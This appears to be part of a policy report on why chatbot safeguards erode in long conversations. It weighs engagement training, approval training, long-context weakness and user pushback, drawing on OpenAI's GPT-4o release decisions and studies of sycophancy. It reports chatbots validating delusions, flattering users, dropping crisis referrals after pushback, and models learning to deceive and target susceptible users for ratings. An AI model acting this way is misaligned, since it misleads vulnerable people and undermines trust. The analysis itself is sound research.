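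False alarms can also harm people in real danger. A man who has seen the same crisis line number after ten complaints about work may not read it on the night he needs it, and a reviewer who has just opened seven harmless conversations may skim the eighth. No study has established how often either happens with chatbots.

Companies could find out much of this without new technology. Each month, independent clinicians could read a random sample of conversations from consenting users, including conversations the system had not flagged, much as the clinicians did for Ash. The company could then publish the share of flags that were wrong, the number of dangers the system missed and what the chatbot did after each mistake. It should count repeated false alarms separately, because an average would obscure cases like the novelist's ten.

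## Whether training for engagement causes the erosion

Audits can show how often a safeguard fails, but not why it weakens as a conversation gets longer. Many critics blame commercial incentives. They say companies built chatbots to keep people talking, and that such a chatbot will drop a safeguard that threatens to end the conversation. If the critics are right, break reminders and routers only limit damage that the company's training keeps causing.

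Engagement-optimised training means training or selecting models by how much or how often people use them. It is one of at least four possible causes of erosion, and a remedy for one may have no effect on the others.

### Four ways a safeguard could wear down

For example, an accountant might believe that the security services are watching her. When she first mentions it, the chatbot says there is probably an ordinary explanation and suggests she talk to someone she trusts. A hundred messages later, it is helping her work out which neighbour is informing on her.

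Engagement training could cause this change if versions of the model that kept people chatting scored better in training or were more likely to be chosen for release. "Get some sleep and ring your sister" tends to end a session, while "What else have you noticed?" tends to prolong it. A model trained or selected for return visits would ask that kind of question more often, and the user's answers would add to the delusion.

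Training for approval produces sycophancy as a by-product, even if the company doesn't care how long users stay. Developers commonly have people rate or compare replies, then train the model to write replies that score well. People like others to agree with them, so the model learns to agree with them.

Long-context weakness is a technical failing. Late in a conversation, the model's instructions about delusions can be a hundred messages back. If the developer did most of its safety training on short exchanges, the model has had little practice at responding carefully in long ones. It also tends to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, so one reply that accepts a delusion makes another more likely.

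Pushback comes from the user, as when the accountant rejects every cautious reply and adds details that only she can vouch for. A model that keeps its position after one objection may abandon it after ten.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Engagement | Versions that a company chose because people returned to them erode faster than the versions it rejected |
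| Approval | Models agree more as ratings count for more in training, even in products that gain nothing from long sessions |
| Long-context weakness | Models also get worse late in programming or arithmetic tasks, with a user who never objects |
| Pushback | Failures rise with the number of objections, whatever the number of messages |

Training for engagement and approval explains why a model is too agreeable, but it should make the model too agreeable from its first reply. Erosion means that the model gets worse as the conversation goes on. A rough calculation shows how a constant tendency to give in could look like erosion. Suppose that each time the accountant insists, the chatbot has a 2 per cent chance of giving in, and that it never recovers once it has. After 30 such messages, it will have given in during about 45 of every 100 conversations (1 − 0.98^30). If training made the model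 more agreeable and raised the chance to 4 per cent, the figure would be about 71. Real models sometimes recover, which would lower both numbers. The model in this example is no weaker at message 30 than at message 1, but its safeguards seem to erode because it has had 30 chances to give in.

### The engagement charge and OpenAI's answer

Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, and a co-author wrote in Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) that the "highest priority in all LLM programming has been to maximize user engagement". They argue that chatbots therefore tend to validate users, which suits people with everyday worries but makes chatbots "tragically incompetent" at helping patients who need someone to question their beliefs. They cite a guide to marketing analysis for the claim about priorities, which is weak support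 for a statement about how companies train models. They describe their evidence of harm as anecdotal.

A December 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times argued that OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering to bring people back, and that people who chatted for hours a day suffered most because guardrails degrade most in long conversations. On this account, engagement training could do harm by making conversations longer, even if it didn't change the model's behaviour at any given message. Suppose the chance of a dangerous reply is 1 in 10,000 for each of the first 40 messages and 5 in 10,000 for each one after that. If a more engaging model stretches a typical conversation from 40 messages to 60, the expected number of dangerous replies becomes 3.5 times as high.

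The plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's design. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025), the Raines' complaint describes ChatGPT as "functioning exactly as designed" and says it sent Adam affirming messages to keep him engaged. Arizona's attorney general alleges that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to maximise compulsive use among minors. Her press release, quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), also alleges "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails". A court could find that this tendency existed without finding that OpenAI wanted compulsive use. Neither claim had been established in court when the states sued, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted.

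OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the New York Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals. She said it also pays attention to whether they return, because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

Wong therefore accepts that OpenAI tracks return visits but disputes what they mean. She is right that people go back to things that work. But a count of visits can't distinguish someone who came back because ChatGPT fixed her spreadsheet from the widower who breaks his one o'clock promise every night, because both are counted as returning users.

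### What the documents show about OpenAI's choices

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. It also cites Altman's repeated praise of *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his operating system. The strategy paper's description is uncomfortable given the evidence on loneliness, but neither it nor Altman's praise shows what OpenAI rewarded in training.

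The New York Times investigation examines the training much more directly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some anonymously. In early 2023, OpenAI began measuring how often people used ChatGPT, which some staff found controversial. By April 2025, when the company was choosing an update to GPT-4o, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

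Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. OpenAI then gave these to some users in an A/B test to compare their responses. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and objected that it prolonged conversations and flattered users too much. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. Users complained at once, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it.

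The team's objection came from what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". According to the company's account, which Willison quotes, these checks are meant to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. This check caught the problem, but the company based its decision on the usage figures.

Selecting HH counts as engagement-optimised training under the definition used here, because return visits helped decide which version the public got. That is stronger evidence than a strategy paper. But HH was the default for only a few days, and it can't explain Adam Raine's conversations because he died on 11 April, two weeks before its release. GG, the March version that replaced HH, is more relevant to cases like his. Altman's complaint that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y" covered GG too, yet OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science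 and coding. That decision put product quality ahead of fixing sycophancy, but it doesn't show that OpenAI chose GG because people came back to it.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. He told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A target like this gives everyone at the company a reason to favour a warmer model. Commercial pressure was plainly strong, but it didn't determine every decision. Two months earlier OpenAI had released GPT-5, which validated users less, and lost some popularity as a result.

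To prove that training for engagement caused the erosion, critics would need to show that OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT more, that measures of use shaped the model, and that the model lost its safeguards faster in long conversations as a result. Good evidence supports the first point, and employees' accounts show that usage figures influenced at least one release. Nobody has published a test of whether the safeguards in HH or GG eroded faster than those in the versions OpenAI rejected.

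### What training on approval does

When OpenAI investigated HH, it found a problem in the training as well as in the selection. *Expanding on sycophancy* explained that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

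A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, but not whether they stayed longer or came back. OpenAI could have made the same mistake even if it had no interest in retention. In practice, approval and engagement are hard to separate because people tend to return to what they like. HH did well on both in the A/B test.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested approval training directly by optimizing language models for ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only about 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Susceptible users may be easier to identify in a simulation than in real life. Still, the result suggests that a model could pass a safety test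 that reports an average while failing the few people most likely to be harmed.

Real users reward agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 models with people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). The models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. They also sided with the user in 51 per cent of Reddit forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong.

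Seven of the 11 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't see whether someone running their own copy comes back to it, so those models' sycophancy more likely comes from training on ratings than from training on retention. The inference is loose, because some of the same developers also run their own chatbots, where they could track retention.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with people who got a disapproving chatbot, those who got a sycophantic one rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its replies 9 per cent higher and their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher.

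This supports the idea that flattery increases engagement, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. According to their preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the two chatbots by giving GPT-4o opposite instructions. One had to treat the user's actions as justified and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have preferred the flattering chatbot partly because the other one criticised them. The study had no neutral chatbot, which the researchers acknowledge, and it measured what people said they would do after one session. It also didn't compare training methods. Cheng and colleagues write that optimising for immediate satisfaction "has likely already shifted" models towards appeasement, which is a reasonable inference from the experiments but not one of their results.

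Training can make a chatbot more sycophantic even without ratings or usage data. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies. The warm models' error rates were higher than the originals' by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The warm models were also about 40 per cent more likely to affirm a user's false belief.

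To check whether warmth was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, neutral style. The cold versions did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. So a company could make its chatbot worse for sad people by trying to make it kind. But the models' makers had already trained them, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human raters may have taught models to favour warmth over correctness, a tendency that more training could amplify.

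The warm models still refused plainly harmful requests about as often as the originals. A chatbot like this might refuse to help the accountant hurt her neighbour while agreeing that he is spying on her. The main tests used single questions, so they don't show whether a warm model gets worse over a hundred messages.

### Decline in conversations without emotion

If models also deteriorate in routine conversations, flattery and attachment can't be the whole cause. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested 15 models on tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. The models received the same information either in one message or piece by piece from a simulated user. Their average performance was 39 per cent lower when the information came in pieces. They often guessed too early what the user wanted, then relied on the guess and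 failed to recover.

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI made one of the 15 models, OLMo 2, and publishes its training recipe. The recipe doesn't reward return visits, yet OLMo 2 got worse too. This is good evidence that models can deteriorate over several messages without engagement training. It is weaker evidence about safeguards, because forgetting what a program should do is different from giving in to a deluded user. The conversations were also short, and newer models may do better.

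Bing's chatbot also suggests that training for engagement isn't the cause. When it went wrong in long conversations in February 2023, OpenAI, whose technology it used, was only starting to measure how often people returned to ChatGPT. The chatbot declared its love for a journalist, but it also made threats, which are unlikely to bring customers back. How Microsoft adapted the model isn't public, so this doesn't rule out every commercial influence.

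Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o is a rough check on approval training, because OpenAI made GPT-5 less validating. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford compared the two models in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave excellent specific advice, but could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. If she is right, reducing sycophancy didn't fix the weakness in long conversations. Wong replied that OpenAI had made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

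Commercial motives alone can't explain why safeguards eroded in some models and not in others, because all the companies share those motives. OpenAI and Anthropic both want customers to return, but GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 grew more cautious as the conversation lengthened in the test with the deluded user. Differences in how the companies trained their models might explain the variation.

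### How much pushback explains

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do in their personal lives. A classifier labelled whether Claude had been sycophantic, for example by abandoning its position when challenged or giving praise that an idea didn't merit. It flagged sycophancy in 18 per cent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 per cent of those where the user didn't.

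Pushback alone can't account for most of this sycophancy, because most people don't push back. Suppose 150 of 1,000 users do, which is about the average Anthropic reports. At sycophancy rates of 18% with pushback and about 9% without it, 27 of them would get a sycophantic conversation, as would about 77 of the other 850.

Claude was sycophantic in 25 per cent of relationship advice conversations, and users pushed back in 21 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent of other conversations. If pushback has the same effect there as in general, the extra six percentage points of pushback would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point. Something else about relationship conversations must matter more, perhaps that Claude hears only one person's side.

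The comparison also mixes the effect of pushback with the effects of other differences between conversations. Conversations in which people argue are probably longer, so Claude has more chances to flatter someone. People may also object more when they arrive with a strong view, which could affect Claude's replies from the start. To isolate the effect of pushback, researchers would have to make copies of the same conversation and add an objection to a random half of them.

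Anthropic thinks Claude gives way because the company trained it to be helpful and empathetic, and staying neutral is harder when a user pushes back and tells only one side of the story. The company trained its next models on practice scenarios based on the ways people had pushed back. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship conversations half as often as Opus 4.6, but Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training contributed because much else changed between the models.

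A user in crisis may push back as mildly as saying "no thanks" to a helpline number. Newer models stop offering the referral sooner than older ones did, which is equally consistent with training for engagement and with an effort to make models sound less preachy.

### What each explanation means for policy

If engagement training causes the erosion, companies need to change how they measure success. A regulator could forbid them from using time spent or return visits to choose between models, at least for emotional conversations. It could also require them to give a safety team the power to block a release, since OpenAI's tone team could only object to HH, not stop it. The eight states also want to recover profits that they say OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, which would directly reduce the incentive to train for engagement. Break reminders would still help some people, but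 a company that benefits from engagement would have a reason to make them easy to ignore.

Those rules would miss the cause if the erosion comes from training on users' approval. A charity that ran a chatbot at a loss and trained it on thumbs-up ratings could end up with one that flatters users just as much. It would do better to give instant ratings less weight, ask users a week later whether the advice had helped, and refuse to release a model that failed a test for sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require such tests before release. Dropping ratings altogether would be a mistake, because they also help a company notice when its chatbot has been cold or refused for no good reason.

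If safeguards erode because models handle long contexts poorly, developers would need to train and test them at 10, 100 and 500 messages, and repeat important instructions near the latest message, as Anthropic's reminder does. A trigger based on length would be easier to defend, because the weakness would be in the model rather than the user. Whether a company wanted people hooked would also matter less in court, since selling long conversations without testing the safeguards at that length could be careless whatever the motive.

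Pushback is the most awkward cause to remedy because users are often right to object. The chatbot should believe the nurse when she says she is fine and wants to go on writing about her mother, but not the accountant when she says for the tenth time that she is certain about the neighbour. A model trained never to yield would handle the accountant better and the nurse worse. Training therefore has to teach models to distinguish new information from repetition, and tests should include both users who are right to object and users who are wrong.

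### A comparison that could settle the question

OpenAI could answer part of the question with models it has already trained. If it still has HH, GG and the versions it rejected in April 2025, independent researchers could run the same long conversations through all of them and count failures at each stage. If the versions that brought people back most often also deteriorated fastest, that would be the first direct evidence that training for engagement causes the erosion. The result would be suggestive at best, because there were only a few finalists and they differed in many ways.

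Researchers would also need to know which signals OpenAI rewarded, how heavily it weighted each one, which measures it used to choose between finished versions, and who could veto a release. Companies could publish this without revealing anyone's conversations. If they won't, the plaintiffs in the coordinated cases can ask for it in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents.

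A controlled training experiment would be more convincing. Researchers would train copies of one model in three ways: on experts' judgements of helpfulness, on those judgements plus users' ratings, and on those judgements plus whether users came back the next day. They would do each kind of training once with safety examples from short conversations only and once with examples from long ones too. They should repeat each of the six training runs several times, because the same training can produce different results.

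They would then send every version the same worrying message, either at the start of a conversation or after a hundred other messages. Half of the long conversations would be harmless ones about gardening, and half would contain repeated objections. A decline after the gardening conversations would suggest long-context weakness, while a decline only after the objections would suggest that pushback was the cause.

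If engagement training speeds up the erosion, failures should rise faster in the version trained on return visits than in the version trained on experts' judgements. Suppose the version trained on experts' judgements fails 2 per cent of the time at the start and 12 per cent after a hundred messages. If the version trained on return visits goes from 5 to 15 per cent, engagement training has made the model worse throughout without speeding up the erosion. If it goes from 5 to 30 per cent, the critics are right that engagement training speeds up the erosion.

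Testing would take only about 690 simulated conversations for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10 and 15 per cent. University researchers could train most of the versions from open models, but data on return visits would be harder to get, because only the companies know which replies bring people back the next day.
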